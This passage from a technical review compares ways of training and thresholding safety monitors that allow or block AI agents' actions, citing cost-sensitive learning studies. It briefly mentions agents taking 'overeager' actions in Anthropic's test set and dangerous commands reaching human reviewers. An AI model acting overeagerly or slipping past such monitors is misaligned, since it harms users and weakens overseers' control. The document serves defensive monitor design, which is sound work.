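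Late alarms lose value for a similar reason. *RESCUE* (2026) examines monitors for robots that can stop and reset when a task is going badly. One monitor caught 88% of failures, but on average it raised the alarm only at step 133 of 220. Resetting would have been worthwhile only with a false-alarm rate below 1.01%, and the monitor's rate was 7.25%.

Improving the response to a failure monitor's alarms can make the monitor useful. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) describes a system for software agents that limits the monitor's false alarms and lets the restarted agent reuse earlier edits. Jain and Vedam report that the system saved money and recovered failed tasks.

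### What these results count against

The break-even rule from the ALFWorld pilot has the same form as the gate's threshold, a/(a + b), with the disruption rate d in place of the harm from a false block and the recovery rate r in place of the harm from a miss. If r and d were the same at every point in every task, the advantage of intervening would be (r + d)p − d, which rises steadily with the risk of failure p. Risk would then be enough to decide when to intervene, and an operator would want it calibrated to apply a threshold of 82%. Vasudev and colleagues used a threshold of 0.6 for every agent and benchmark. Their results are evidence against trusting a high AUROC and against choosing a threshold without measuring what the intervention does, but not against calibration.

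Zhang and colleagues' results apply when r and d vary from point to point. The case for calibrated probabilities doesn't cover handoffs in that setting, because it assumes that the loss from handing off depends only on whether the action is harmful. An operator deciding whether to hand off also needs to know whether the stronger model can still finish the task, and a calibrated failure risk doesn't include that information.

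But the remedy that worked best in the main test also relied on prediction. The monitor estimated the utility of continuing and the utility of the handoff, and a separate rule compared them. Its random forests were trained to predict those utilities accurately, whereas a model trained on the SPO loss is trained on regret. This is predict-then-optimize with a better choice of what to predict. The method that used only failure labels was also predict-then-optimize, but it made only half of the necessary predictions.

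In a supplementary comparison, Zhang and colleagues tested a method even closer to what supporters of calibration recommend, which predicted each action's probability of success and combined it with the known payoffs. Its regret on ALFWorld was 0.010, against 0.050 for predicting utilities directly and 0.491 for a threshold on failure risk. On ScienceWorld, predicting utilities directly was slightly better, with a regret of 0.178 against 0.206. The comparison pooled data across runs and included monitors that could see some of the intervention's output, so a deployed system would have higher regret than these figures.

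Separate probabilities also let the operator change the payoffs without re-estimating the probabilities, which is the flexibility that makes calibration attractive. Suppose the stronger model has a 70% chance of success. With the original payoffs, a handoff is worth 0.35, which is better than stopping. If the operator later decides that a failure is five times as bad, the handoff is worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 5 − 0.05, or −0.85, and the gate should stop.

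Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether calibrating these new predictions improves decisions. The nearest evidence is in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, where Verma and Nalisnick (2022) studied estimates of whether a human expert would be right. Mozannar and Sontag's training method leads to the right deferral decisions in theory, but in an image-classification test its output implied a probability of expert correctness above 1 for 39% of images. Even after Verma and Nalisnick capped those values at 1, the expected calibration error was 7.58%. Their own method reduced the error to 3.01%, and its accuracy was similar or better in tasks ranging from detecting hate speech to diagnosing skin lesions. Calibrating the relevant quantity therefore didn't make decisions worse, though the study doesn't show that calibration caused any improvement.

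The same question arises for a safety gate that can hand risky commands to a human reviewer. Suppose a command has a 30% chance of being harmful, and the loss is 1 for blocking a harmless command and 19 for allowing a harmful one. The expected loss is 5.7 if the gate allows the command and 0.7 if it blocks it. A reviewer who catches 99% of harmful commands and approves all harmless ones would reduce the expected loss to about 0.06, plus the loss from the interruption. The paid testers in Anthropic's trial stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and with a reviewer like that the expected loss would be about 4.9. The risk score is 0.30 in both cases, but handing off is probably the best choice with the first reviewer and clearly worse than blocking with the second.

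After choosing what to estimate, developers still have to choose how to train the estimator. Mozannar and Sontag compared two approaches that both take the expert into account. One trains a classifier and a separate model of the expert's accuracy, then compares the two models' confidence. The other trains a single network to reduce the combined errors of model and expert. With unlimited data and flexible enough models, both lead to the best decisions. With 2,000 training images and a simulated expert who was perfect on half the categories, the first approach was right 62.3% of the time and the second 70.1%. On a hate-speech task with about 15,000 training examples, the two were nearly equal, at 92.4% and 92.9% for one of the simulated experts.

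## Which method learns better from limited data and imperfect models

The training method matters because real monitors learn from a few thousand labelled actions and use models that only approximate the truth. In theory, limited data favors estimating probabilities first, while an imperfect model favors training on decisions.

### When the model family contains the truth

*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to turn n observations into a decision. *Estimate-then-optimize*, a form of predict-then-optimize, fits a probability model by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable, and then takes the best decision under that model. For yes-or-no outcomes, maximum likelihood is the same as training on log loss. *Integrated estimation-optimization*,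 a form of decision-focused learning, uses the same model but chooses the parameters whose decisions would have led to the lowest average loss on the observed data. *Sample average approximation* uses no model and picks the decision with the lowest average loss on the data.

If the model family contains the true distribution, the regret R of all three methods shrinks roughly as 1/n. Elmachtoub and colleagues therefore multiply each regret by n and compare the random quantities G that the results approach. Under standard smoothness conditions, they prove that

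G(estimate first) ⪯ G(integrated) ⪯ G(sample average),

where X ⪯ Y means that P(X > t) ≤ P(Y > t) for every t. This relation is *stochastic dominance*. Whatever level of regret an operator fears, estimating first makes it no more likely than the integrated method does, once the sample is large. A comparison of averages would be weaker, since a method could have a low average regret and still produce more disasters.

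The proof uses two facts. First, expected cost is lowest at the true parameter θ₀, so its slope there is zero, and the regret from a nearby estimate θ is about ½H(θ − θ₀)², where H is the curvature of the cost at θ₀. Second, the Cramér-Rao bound sets a lower limit on how much an unbiased estimate varies from sample to sample. Maximum likelihood reaches that limit as the data grow, so it gives the most precise parameters, and hence the lowest regret, even though it ignores the costs.

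The classic example is the newsvendor problem, in which a shop orders stock before knowing the demand. Suppose each unit short costs 5, each unit left over costs 1, and daily demand follows a bell curve with a known standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean. The best order is 0.97 above the mean, which covers demand on five days out of six. The estimate-first method averages past demand and adds 0.97. The integrated method orders the amount that would have covered demand on five-sixths of past days. When the number of past days, n, is large, the variance of the order is 1/n for the first method and about 2.2/n for the second, so the integrated method has about 2.2 times the average regret. It is less precise because the effect of ordering slightly more depends only on whether demand exceeded the stock each day, while the average also uses how large the demand was.

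### When the model family is wrong

If no member of the family matches the truth, the estimate-first method, which uses maximum likelihood, ends up selecting the member with the best overall fit, while the integrated method selects the one whose decisions have the lowest regret. As data grows, their regrets approach constants, κ(estimate first) ≥ κ(integrated) ≥ 0, while the regret of sample average approximation still goes to zero. This reverses the earlier order of the three methods.

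Elmachtoub and colleagues tested this on simulated newsvendor problems. In one problem with five products, product j had a mean demand of 3j and a standard deviation of 1. Both models had to learn only the multiplier 3, but the correct model used the true standard deviation, while the wrong one assumed standard deviations of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. With 10 to 50 observations, estimating first had the lowest regret under the correct model and the highest under the wrong one.

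With the wrong model, the shop orders about 7.8 units of product 1 when 4.0 would be best, no matter how precisely it knows the mean. The integrated method can compensate with a multiplier that is too low, but this also cuts the order for product 5, which was already right, so the method can only compromise between the two products. Sample average approximation avoids this problem by setting each order from that product's own records.

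They also varied the size of the error by blending the correct and incorrect standard deviations. When the blend was close to the correct model, estimating first did best, and every method improved with more data. As the blend moved away from the correct model, the order gradually reversed, and the regret of both model-based methods stopped falling with more data. The same reversal appeared in a two-asset investment problem when the model swapped the assets' standard deviations.

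### How wrong the model has to be

Every model is at least slightly wrong, so the 2023 theorem, taken literally, would mean never estimating first. In *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) call that result "discontinuous" because even an infinitesimal error in the model flips the ranking of the methods. They split the regret into a constant, a part that shrinks as 1/√n and a part that shrinks as 1/n. The integrated method is never worse on the constant, and it has no 1/√n part because the cost is flat around the parameters it converges to. Maximum likelihood may converge to parameters where the cost still slopes, so small estimation errors change the cost in direct proportion. Any advantage from estimating first can therefore come only from the 1/n part. When the model is nearly right, this advantage mainly makes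 very large regrets less common.

The amount of data determines which method does better. Suppose the shop with one product assumes a standard deviation of 1.1 when the truth is 1. If it estimates first, it will order about 0.097 too much on average, however long it collects data. Its expected regret is proportional to 0.097² + 1/n, compared with 2.2/n for the integrated method. Estimating first therefore does better until the shop has about 130 days of data, after which the integrated method does better. If the assumed standard deviation were off by 1% instead of 10%, the crossover would come at about 13,000 days.

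*The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) develops this comparison into a general theory. It compares model error of size n^−α with sampling noise of order n^−1/2. Estimating first is best when α is above 1/2, because noise dominates, and worst when α is below 1/2, because the model's error dominates. When the two are of similar size, no ranking of the methods holds in general. The integrated method has intermediate bias and variance, and it had the lowest regret in the paper's simulations of this balanced case.

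Some model errors hardly affect decisions. A bell curve tilted slightly to one side is no longer a bell curve, but it is nearly the same as one shifted sideways. Lan and colleagues show that maximum likelihood can compensate for this kind of error by adjusting the model's parameters, with almost no bias in the decision. A builder who knows that a monitor's model is wrong therefore also needs to know whether the error changes decisions and whether the fitted parameters can compensate for it.

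### Faster learning for allow-or-block decisions

The theorems above assume that decisions vary continuously, as a shop's order size does, and that costs curve smoothly around the best decision. They don't directly cover a gate, which can only allow or block. *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) studies problems with linear costs, which include the gate. It compares two methods. One fits a regression and acts on its predictions, and the other chooses the model whose decisions have the lowest cost on the training data. The paper assumes that the model family contains the true relationship.

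In the worst case, the regret of both methods shrinks only as 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors. That worst case has many near-ties, where one decision is barely better than the other. Let Δ be the difference in expected cost between the two decisions, which for a gate with costs of 1 and 19 is |1 − 20p|. Hu and colleagues measure how rare close calls are with an exponent α, unrelated to the one above, such that

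P(0 < Δ ≤ δ) ≤ (constant × δ)^α for every δ > 0.

With α = 0, there is no restriction. With α = 1, the share of actions within a narrow band around the threshold shrinks at least in proportion to the band's width, which is typical when risks are spread smoothly. Larger values mean fewer close calls. Provided the regression's errors are small for nearly every input and not just on average, the regret shrinks at these rates:

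| α | Estimating first | Data needed to cut regret tenfold | Training on decisions | Data needed to cut regret tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | n^−1/2 | 100 times | n^−1/2 | 100 times |
| 1 | n^−1 | 10 times | n^−2/3 | 32 times |
| 2 | n^−3/2 | 4.6 times | n^−3/4 | 22 times |

The general exponents are (1 + α)/2 for regression and (1 + α)/(2 + α) for training on decisions. Hu and colleagues also prove that if the only assumption is that the family contains the best decision rule, no method can guarantee a faster rate than training on decisions. Regression can do better because it relies on the stronger assumption that the family contains the true relationship between features and costs.

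They illustrate the difference with a single threshold. In terms of a gate, a feature x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the net cost of blocking is x plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The builder knows the cost rises one-for-one with x but doesn't know where it crosses zero. Regression estimates the crossing point from the average of all n observations, which gives an expected regret of 1/(2n). The other method tries different thresholds and keeps the one with the lowest total cost on the data. In 500 simulations at each of many sample sizes between 32 and 2,048, regret fell as n^−1.02 for regression and n^−0.669 for the other method, almost exactly as the theory predicts for α = 1.

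### The information a decision loss discards

Training on decisions is slower here because two thresholds between the same neighbouring observations lead to identical decisions on the training data, and so have the same decision loss. Without noise, regression would find the exact crossing point from one observation, while the regret from minimizing decision loss would shrink only as 1/n².

Liu argues that, in general, turning predictions into decisions, and decisions into losses, filters out much of the information in the data. This helps focus learning on the decision when the model is misspecified, but when the model is well specified, it discards evidence that would have improved the estimates.

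At a threshold of 0.05, the decision loss for a harmless action is the same whether its score is 0.06, 0.40 or 0.90. Log loss penalizes the three scores differently, and training on it lowers each of them. Because the monitor uses the same weights for every action, training on an action scored 0.40 also changes scores near 0.05. Log loss therefore uses data efficiently if the model has the right form. If it doesn't, data from distant cases can distort the monitor's scores, as when data on file deletions made the logistic regression rank web requests in the wrong order.

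The usual substitutes for the decision loss keep some of this information. A weighted hinge loss penalizes a correct decision if the prediction is too close to the threshold, and a model trained with a weighted log loss learns from every case. The n^−2/3 rate applies to minimizing the decision loss itself, so it probably overstates the disadvantage of these substitutes.

Hu and colleagues tested one substitute, SPO+, on a simulated problem of finding the cheapest route through a grid with 40 road segments. They tried a correct model, a linear model that was too simple, and a flexible kernel model, each with 50 to 1,000 observations. Least squares did better than SPO+ with the correct and flexible models. SPO+ did better with the overly simple model, but its regret was still high, and least squares with the flexible model did much better. For the flexible model with more than 500 observations,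 they had to train SPO+ with a less exact method, which may have added to its regret. They note that the guarantee for SPO+ requires a correct model, which is when they would expect ordinary regression to do better anyway.

### Linear probes and fine-tuned language models

These papers don't study monitors for AI agents, so applying their results to monitors requires inference. A *linear probe* is a small classifier that computes a weighted sum of a language model's internal activations. The log-odds of harm may not be a linear function of those activations, so a probe is probably misspecified. Training on decision loss should help when there are many labels, because the error from the probe's limited form should then outweigh sampling noise. With few labels, noise should matter more, which favors log loss.

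A fine-tuned language model can represent far more complicated relationships, so its family is more likely to contain something close to the truth. That also favors log loss, but the theorems don't prove that log loss learns better with such a model. The 2023 theorem requires a single best setting of the parameters, whereas many settings of a large network can give the same outputs. The fast rates require errors that are small for nearly every input. Hu and colleagues can show this for some simpler models, such as linear ones, but their result doesn't extend to a fine-tuned language model.

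The theorems also compare decisions made directly from the fitted model. If the builder of a probe trained with log loss instead chooses its threshold by testing different values, training on decisions can do better only if it ranks actions better, which is harder than doing better under the theorems' conditions.

A builder could check whether the data or the model's form is the main limit by training both kinds of monitor on 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 labelled actions and comparing their errors on new actions, weighted by severity. If the log-loss monitor stops improving and the decision-trained one overtakes it, the model's form is probably the problem. The route experiment suggests trying a more flexible model before changing the loss.

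### When harmful examples are rare

The amount of useful data depends mostly on the number of harmful examples, which may be tiny. Suppose a builder has 10,000 labelled actions, of which 100 are harmful, and 200 of the 10,000 belong to a group with a true risk of 4%. If the gate blocks actions with a risk above 5%, it should allow the whole group. On average, 8 of the 200 will be harmful, but in about 18% of samples 11 or more will be, and a monitor that minimizes the observed loss for this group will learn to block it.

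Log loss can also use the other harmful actions. If the model's risk curve has the right shape and only its overall level is unknown, nearly all 100 harmful examples help estimate that level. If most actions are low-risk, the group would then look riskier than 5% in only one or two samples out of a hundred. Real monitors have much more to learn than one level, so the advantage of log loss would be smaller. If the curve has the wrong shape, the extra examples could push the estimate in the wrong direction.

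Lower thresholds make the shortage worse. At a threshold of 0.001, a group with a true risk of 0.0008 would need 10,000 labelled actions, 50 times as many, to contain the same eight harmful examples on average. Anthropic's test set of real overeager actions had only 52 cases.

Elmachtoub and colleagues (2023) warn that a correct model may need so many parameters that a small, wrong model makes better decisions on limited data. A builder with 100 harmful examples may therefore choose a simple probe knowing that it is misspecified, and face both a large model error and a lot of noise. Neither method is guaranteed to do better then. Training with log loss and choosing a threshold afterwards seems the safer starting point, because training on decisions depends most on harmful examples near the threshold, which are the scarcest.

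## What direct comparisons found

The theorems don't establish how often a real model is wrong enough for training on decisions to help, but researchers have compared the two methods on the same data many times. In yes-or-no problems, training for accurate probabilities and weighing the consequences of each decision afterwards has usually done about as well as training on decisions, or slightly better. In problems with many linked choices, such as planning a route, training on decisions has often done better, sometimes by a wide margin.

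### Nine business datasets

The comparison closest to a monitor and its gate is *Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize?* (Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues, 2022). It uses nine public datasets in which a business decides whether to act on each case: two on payment fraud, two on direct marketing, two on customers who might cancel a subscription, and three on lending. The datasets range from 7,032 to 590,540 cases, and the share of positive cases ranges from 0.16% to 27%.

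In the fraud data, the costs differ by transaction. Investigating a transaction costs 10 whether or not it is fraudulent, and missing a fraud costs the full amount of the transaction. For a transaction of 200, a false alarm wastes 10, and a miss costs 190 more than catching the fraud. The ratio is 19, as in the earlier examples, so the threshold is again 0.05. For a transaction of 2,000, the threshold is 0.005.

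Vanderschueren and colleagues trained three types of model: logistic regression, a neural network with one hidden layer, and gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. They trained each type with three losses. The first was ordinary log loss, and the second was log loss with each case weighted by the cost of getting it wrong. The third was expected cost, which treats the score s as the probability of flagging the case. With a and b again as the costs of a false alarm and a miss, the expected cost for a case with risk p is

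s(1 − p)a + (1 − s)pb.

This is linear in s, so it is lowest at s = 1 when p is above a/(a + b) and at s = 0 when p is below it. The third loss is therefore a form of decision-focused learning with a smoothed decision, and a model that learned perfectly from it would output only 0 or 1.

They then paired all nine models with nine threshold rules. Some rules calculated the threshold from each case's costs or from the average costs, with and without isotonic recalibration. Others tuned a threshold on validation data, used the overall share of positives, or kept the default of 0.5. They twice split each dataset into five parts and tested on each part in turn, using three quarters of the remaining cases for training and one quarter for validation.

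The main measure was *savings*, the share of the cost of the better trivial policy (flag everything or flag nothing) that a model avoids. A model that incurs no costs scores 1, and one that costs more than the trivial policy has a negative score. The calibrated two-score monitor from the earlier example has savings of 0.55, since it costs 412 and flagging nothing costs 912. The table gives average savings over the nine datasets.

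| Model | Training loss | Threshold from each case's costs | Same, after recalibration | One threshold, tuned on validation costs | Threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Log loss | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| | Weighted log loss | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| | Expected cost | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Neural network | Log loss | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| | Weighted log loss | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
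| | Expected cost | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Boosting | Log loss | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| | Weighted log loss | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| | Expected cost | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

The two best results, both 0.41, came from a network and a boosting model trained without cost information and then given a cost-based threshold. With the same threshold rule, training on expected cost gave 0.36 for the network and 0.39 for boosting.

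Logistic regression was the exception, at 0.38 when trained on expected cost and 0.36 when trained on log loss. It is the least flexible of the three models, which fits the theory that training on decisions helps when the model has the wrong form. The cost-trained version also ranked last of the nine models on AUROC, so its improvement on the expensive cases came with lower accuracy elsewhere. But replacing logistic regression with a network gained 0.05, more than twice the gain from changing its loss.

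The threshold mattered far more than the loss function. The same ordinary network had savings of 0.41 with a cost-based threshold and 0.12 with the default threshold of 0.5. Tuning the threshold for the best F1 score worked less well than basing it on costs. For ordinary boosting, it raised F1 from 0.39 to 0.48 but lowered savings from 0.41 to 0.29. Developers often compare guard models by F1, so they may be choosing thresholds that serve their users poorly.

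Small differences in the table deserve little weight because the figures are averages, given without intervals, over nine very different problems. With recalibrated thresholds, average savings across the six models trained with costs ranged from 0.66 on one fraud dataset to −0.08 on one marketing dataset, so a single dataset could produce a gap of 0.02. The results are good evidence that flexible models gained little from cost-based training, but weaker evidence that it harmed them.

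### Counting the costs twice

The low savings of 0.13 and 0.14 in the table have a simple cause. With costs of 1 and 19, a model that learns perfectly from weighted log loss turns a true risk p into a score of

19p / (1 + 18p).

A risk of 0.05 becomes a score of 0.5, which is the correct threshold for the gate. If the operator also calculates a threshold of 0.05 from the same costs and applies it to this score, the gate blocks every action with a true risk above 1/362, or about 0.28%. That would be appropriate if a miss were 361 (19 × 19) times as bad as a false block.

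The weighted models do well when the costs are counted only once. With a threshold of 0.5, the weighted network had savings of 0.40, almost as high as the best models. Recalibration also helps because it removes the effect of the weights from the scores. With a threshold equal to the overall share of positives, average savings for weighted logistic regression fell to −1.33. People use that threshold to correct a model's bias against the rare class, but the weights had already corrected it.

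Brier scores show how far each kind of training moved the scores from true probabilities.

| Training loss | Brier score before recalibration | After |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Weighted log loss | 0.13 to 0.16 | 0.07 to 0.08 |
| Expected cost | 0.19 to 0.24 | 0.07 to 0.08 |

Assigning every case its dataset's overall share of positives would give an average of about 0.09. The cost-trained models' raw scores were therefore worse as probabilities than using no model. These models still made good decisions because their scores tend toward 0 or 1, so almost any threshold separates the high scores from the low ones. Recalibrating them raised the network's savings from 0.36 to 0.39 but lowered boosting's from 0.39 to 0.36.

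A monitor built on a language model can count costs twice even without weighted training. Kudum and colleagues found that costs stated in the prompt can change the probability the model reports. If a cautious prompt raises that probability and the operator also lowers the threshold, the gate will block more than the operator intended, and nothing in the code will look wrong.

### When the gate has only one threshold

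The best result, 0.41, depends on knowing each case's costs at the time of the decision. A bank knows the size of a transaction before it decides whether to investigate, but an agent's gate may have no information about what a database is worth to its owner, and many gates use one threshold for everything. Vanderschueren and colleagues also tested a single threshold, calculated from average costs. They trained the cost-based models twice, once on each case's own costs and once on the averages. The savings below still include the actual cost of every mistake.

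| Model | Log loss | Expected cost, each case's costs | Expected cost, average costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Neural network | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Boosting | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |

With a single threshold, ordinary boosting drops from 0.41 to 0.35, while boosting trained on individual costs stays at 0.39. The cost-trained model could learn which kinds of case tend to be expensive, and its scores still reflect this when the gate doesn't use the costs. If training uses only average costs, the advantage of cost-based training disappears for boosting and shrinks to 0.02 for logistic regression.

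When a gate's operator always counts a false block as 1 and a miss as 19, the last column is the relevant one, and the methods barely differ there. Training on costs is more useful when past incidents have damage figures but the gate can't estimate the damage from a new action. Even then, a builder could train a second model to predict the damage and calculate a threshold for each action from its output.

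### Newer tests on images and text

The earlier comparison used a network with one hidden layer on a table of customer data, a setup very different from a modern monitor. Two newer studies repeated the comparison with larger networks and reached similar conclusions.

Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, trained image classifiers with one category weighted 99 times as heavily as the others, as a hospital might do if missing pneumonia were 99 times as bad as a false alarm. They also trained the same networks without this weighting, then adjusted the predicted probabilities by the same factor of 99. The second group did better even when scored on the weighted loss, which only the first group had trained on.

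For pneumonia in chest X-rays, the average weighted loss over five runs was 0.805 with weighted training and 0.749 with the later adjustment. The adjusted networks had a lower average loss in all seven comparisons, by 1.4% to 27%. The differences in decisions were smaller. The value of the resulting diagnoses rose by 5.8% for pneumonia and not at all for two other conditions.

Autor and colleagues explain this by separating how a classifier learns to tell cases apart in training from how it chooses what to report. Weights correct the reports but can weaken the reward for learning. Suppose two equally common groups of X-rays have true risks of 20% and 60%. A network that can't distinguish them would do best to report 40% for both. Learning the difference lowers ordinary log loss by 0.086 per image. If positive cases are weighted 99 to 1 over negative ones, with weights scaled to average 1,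 it lowers the loss by only 0.0045, because the ideal scores for the two groups are then close together, at 0.96 and 0.99.

Supporters of decision-focused learning would answer that the weights are meant to have this effect, since the groups with 20% and 60% risk are both far above the 1% threshold and the hospital should treat them alike. For groups with risks of 0.5% and 2%, which fall on either side of the threshold, the two losses reward the distinction about equally. But the visual features that separate a 20% risk from a 60% risk may also help with the borderline images, in which case a network that gets little reward for learning those features would do worse on those images.

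Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, tested mistake costs that differ from example to example. Their datasets included 1.8 million online comments rated by people for toxicity and 8,040 photographs of turkeys checked by people for injuries. The more the raters agreed on an example, the higher the cost of misjudging it. For a comment with ten raters, a mistake cost about seven times as much if they were unanimous as if they split six to four. Kang and Mussmann scored each model by the total cost of its mistakes, as a percentage of the cost of getting everything wrong.

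| Training method | Toxic comments | Blood pressure | Injured turkeys | Wild or cultivated plants | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 1.76 | 14.83 | 4.16 | 10.39 | 0.50 |
| Log loss weighted by cost | 1.79 | 14.46 | 3.55 | 11.08 | 0.40 |
| Predicting the signed cost | 1.91 | 14.58 | 3.62 | 10.56 | 0.26 |

No cost-based method consistently beat log loss on the real data. Their clearest gain was on synthetic data, where the inputs almost completely determined the costs. Kang and Mussmann suggest that training on costs helps to the extent that a model can predict the costs from its inputs, although they didn't measure this directly. For the turkey photographs, fine-tuning the whole network with ordinary log loss reduced the cost from 4.2% to 2.3%, a bigger improvement than any cost-based method achieved with a frozen network.

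They also cite a 2019 result by Byrd and Lipton that may explain why weighting examples has so little effect in large networks. When a network is big enough to separate the training examples perfectly, the effect of weighting them fades as training continues. A language model fine-tuned on a few thousand labelled actions could easily be big enough for this to happen.

When costs are based on agreement, the high-cost examples are the clear-cut ones, which a model tends to get right anyway. On the toxic comments, the simplest classifier made errors on 5.3% of examples but incurred only 1.8% of the possible cost. A safety gate can't count on high-cost cases being clear-cut, because an agent's most damaging action may be a routine-looking command run against the wrong server. Ordinary training would then leave more high-cost mistakes to correct, though it's unclear whether weighting could correct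 them.

The main recent evidence for training on costs comes from small samples and simple models. *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-consistency* (2025) reports tests with 500 examples per dataset, averaged over 100 random seeds. In yes-or-no problems, searching for a better threshold improved the models trained on log loss, but models trained on costs still did better. In problems with more than two categories, the search made the log-loss models worse, perhaps because it had to set several thresholds at once.

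This result is relevant to a linear probe trained on a few hundred actions, which is also a simple model with little data. It is evidence against the suggestion that log loss with a tuned threshold is always the safer starting point, and it is consistent with the 2022 results, in which only logistic regression gained from training on costs.

### Routes, schedules and knapsacks

The results look different when a single decision depends on many predictions. In *There is No Silver Bullet*, Geng, Ruan and colleagues (2023) compared 11 methods on eight problems, using a small two-layer network for the predictions. One method was *two-stage* training, also called predict-then-optimize, and the other ten were decision-focused. Their main finding was that decision-focused methods won on seven of the eight problems.

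That count compares two-stage training with whichever other method did best on each problem. The table below gives regret for the seven problems where they measured it, as a percentage of the best possible value for every problem except the portfolio. The last column counts how many of the applicable decision-focused methods beat two-stage training.

| Problem | Two-stage | Best decision-focused | Methods that beat two-stage |
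|---|---|---|---|
| Packing a knapsack, generated data | 6.60% | 6.03% | 4 of 10 |
| Packing a knapsack, energy prices | 8.75% | 8.08% | 4 of 10 |
| Scheduling machines around energy prices | 1.79% | 1.51% | 5 of 9 |
| Dividing an advertising budget among websites | 20.3% | 5.6% | 5 of 9 |
| Choosing the top items from a list | 0.11% | 0.17% | 0 of 9 |
| Matching scientific papers | 93.0% | 91.0% | 9 of 10 |
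| Investment portfolio | 0.243 | 0.160 | 2 of 10 |

Decision-focused methods won 29 of these 67 comparisons. For an engineer choosing one method in advance, the best choice would have been a ranking loss, which trains the model to rank better decisions above worse ones from a stored list. It beat two-stage training on five of the seven problems. SPO+ won on four, including the advertising budget, where it cut regret by nearly three quarters, but its regret on the top-items problem was 160%.

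On the eighth problem, choosing which combination of advertisements to show each customer of a lending platform, the best method raised the estimated benefit from 0.069 to 0.135. The test set had only six groups of customers, so the size of that gain is uncertain. Geng and colleagues chose when to stop training each method, including the two-stage one, by the quality of its decisions on validation data. The two-stage results were therefore already partly tuned for decisions.

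Mandi and colleagues ran a similar benchmark as part of their 2023 survey, mostly with linear models, and varied how badly the model fitted. One task was to find the cheapest route across a grid, with road costs that were a polynomial function of the features. At degree 1, where a linear model is correct, two-stage training had the lowest regret. At degree 2 it tied with SPO+. From degree 4 upwards the best decision-focused methods had lower regret than two-stage training, and at degree 8 nearly all the decision-focused methods did. Elmachtoub and colleagues' theorems predict this reversal.

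Decision-focused learning can also win when the model is flexible. In another of the survey's tests, a convolutional network predicted how hard each square was to cross on terrain maps from the game Warcraft. Every decision-focused method tested beat two-stage training by a wide margin, and two-stage training got worse as the maps grew. A path depends on many squares at once, so the same average error per square is more likely to change the route on a larger map. A gate that judges one action at a time uses a single prediction, so it doesn't have this problem.

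The survey's other results were mixed. Two-stage training did very well on portfolios. SPO+ was slightly better there in most settings, and four other methods were worse. On the scheduling problem, several decision-focused methods took almost 100 times as long to train because they had to solve the optimization problem repeatedly.

In *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning through Cost-Sensitive Regression*, Schutte, Berden and colleagues (2026) found some of the largest gains. They divided each method's regret by the regret of two-stage training on squared error. On a travelling salesperson problem with 100 places, SPO+ reduced regret to 0.11 of that baseline, but it took an hour to train, compared with 39 seconds for squared error. One of their own losses reached 0.28 in 22 seconds. This loss penalizes errors only in the direction that could change the decision and ignores the overall scale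 of the predictions.

The gain was smaller with real house prices. When the task was to buy the most valuable houses within several budgets, SPO+ reduced regret to about 76% to 81% of the baseline. Choosing the wrong decision-focused loss can also increase regret. With 1,000 places to visit, one of the new losses had 7.7 times the regret of squared error.

Part of the advantage came from a weak baseline, squared error. In a first set of three smaller problems, Schutte and colleagues also trained on absolute error, which contains no information about the decision. This reduced regret to between 0.71 and 0.78 of its level under squared error, while SPO+ reduced it to between 0.29 and 0.61. Switching to another ordinary prediction loss therefore achieved roughly half of SPO+'s improvement. Absolute error is less sensitive to the few extreme costs that can dominate a squared-error fit.

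### From bank records to agent logs

None of these studies trained a monitor on an agent's actions, and the agent experiments described earlier compared prediction targets, not training losses. For a gate that allows or blocks single actions, the yes-or-no studies are a better guide than the route studies. The losses that did best on routes can fail badly on such a gate. As shown earlier, SPO+ would make the gate switch at a risk of 50%, no matter how bad it would be to wrongly allow or wrongly block an action. Absolute error would train a monitor to report zero for every action with a risk below 50%.

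The routing results are more relevant to a gate that fills a fixed number of places on a reviewer's list. But choosing the top items from a list was the only problem in Geng and colleagues' benchmark on which no decision-focused method beat two-stage training. Regret on that problem was only 0.11%, so their network had probably learned the true relationship almost exactly. A monitor for rare harms is unlikely to be that accurate, so it is still unclear whether decision-focused training would help with review lists.

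Vanderschueren and colleagues also tested both methods on the nine business datasets using the same costs to set thresholds and to score the results. A monitor's builder often doesn't know the costs that well in advance. An operator may guess that a miss is 19 times as bad as a false block and later find that 200 times would have been closer. A model trained on expected cost would then probably need retraining, because its scores tend toward 0 and 1.

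The test cases also came from the same pool as the training cases, but agents, tools and attackers change. The next two sections cover how these changes affect each kind of monitor.

The number of labelled positive cases is the tightest limit. Even the datasets with the fewest had about 450, with roughly 270 available for training in each round. Anthropic's test set of real overeager actions had 52. At a cost of 19 each, allowing all 52 would cost 988, so a difference of 0.02 in savings, the gap that made logistic regression the exception, would amount to about one missed action. A builder who compared the two training methods on a test set of that size might not be able to tell which was better.

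## How calibrated scores fail when conditions change

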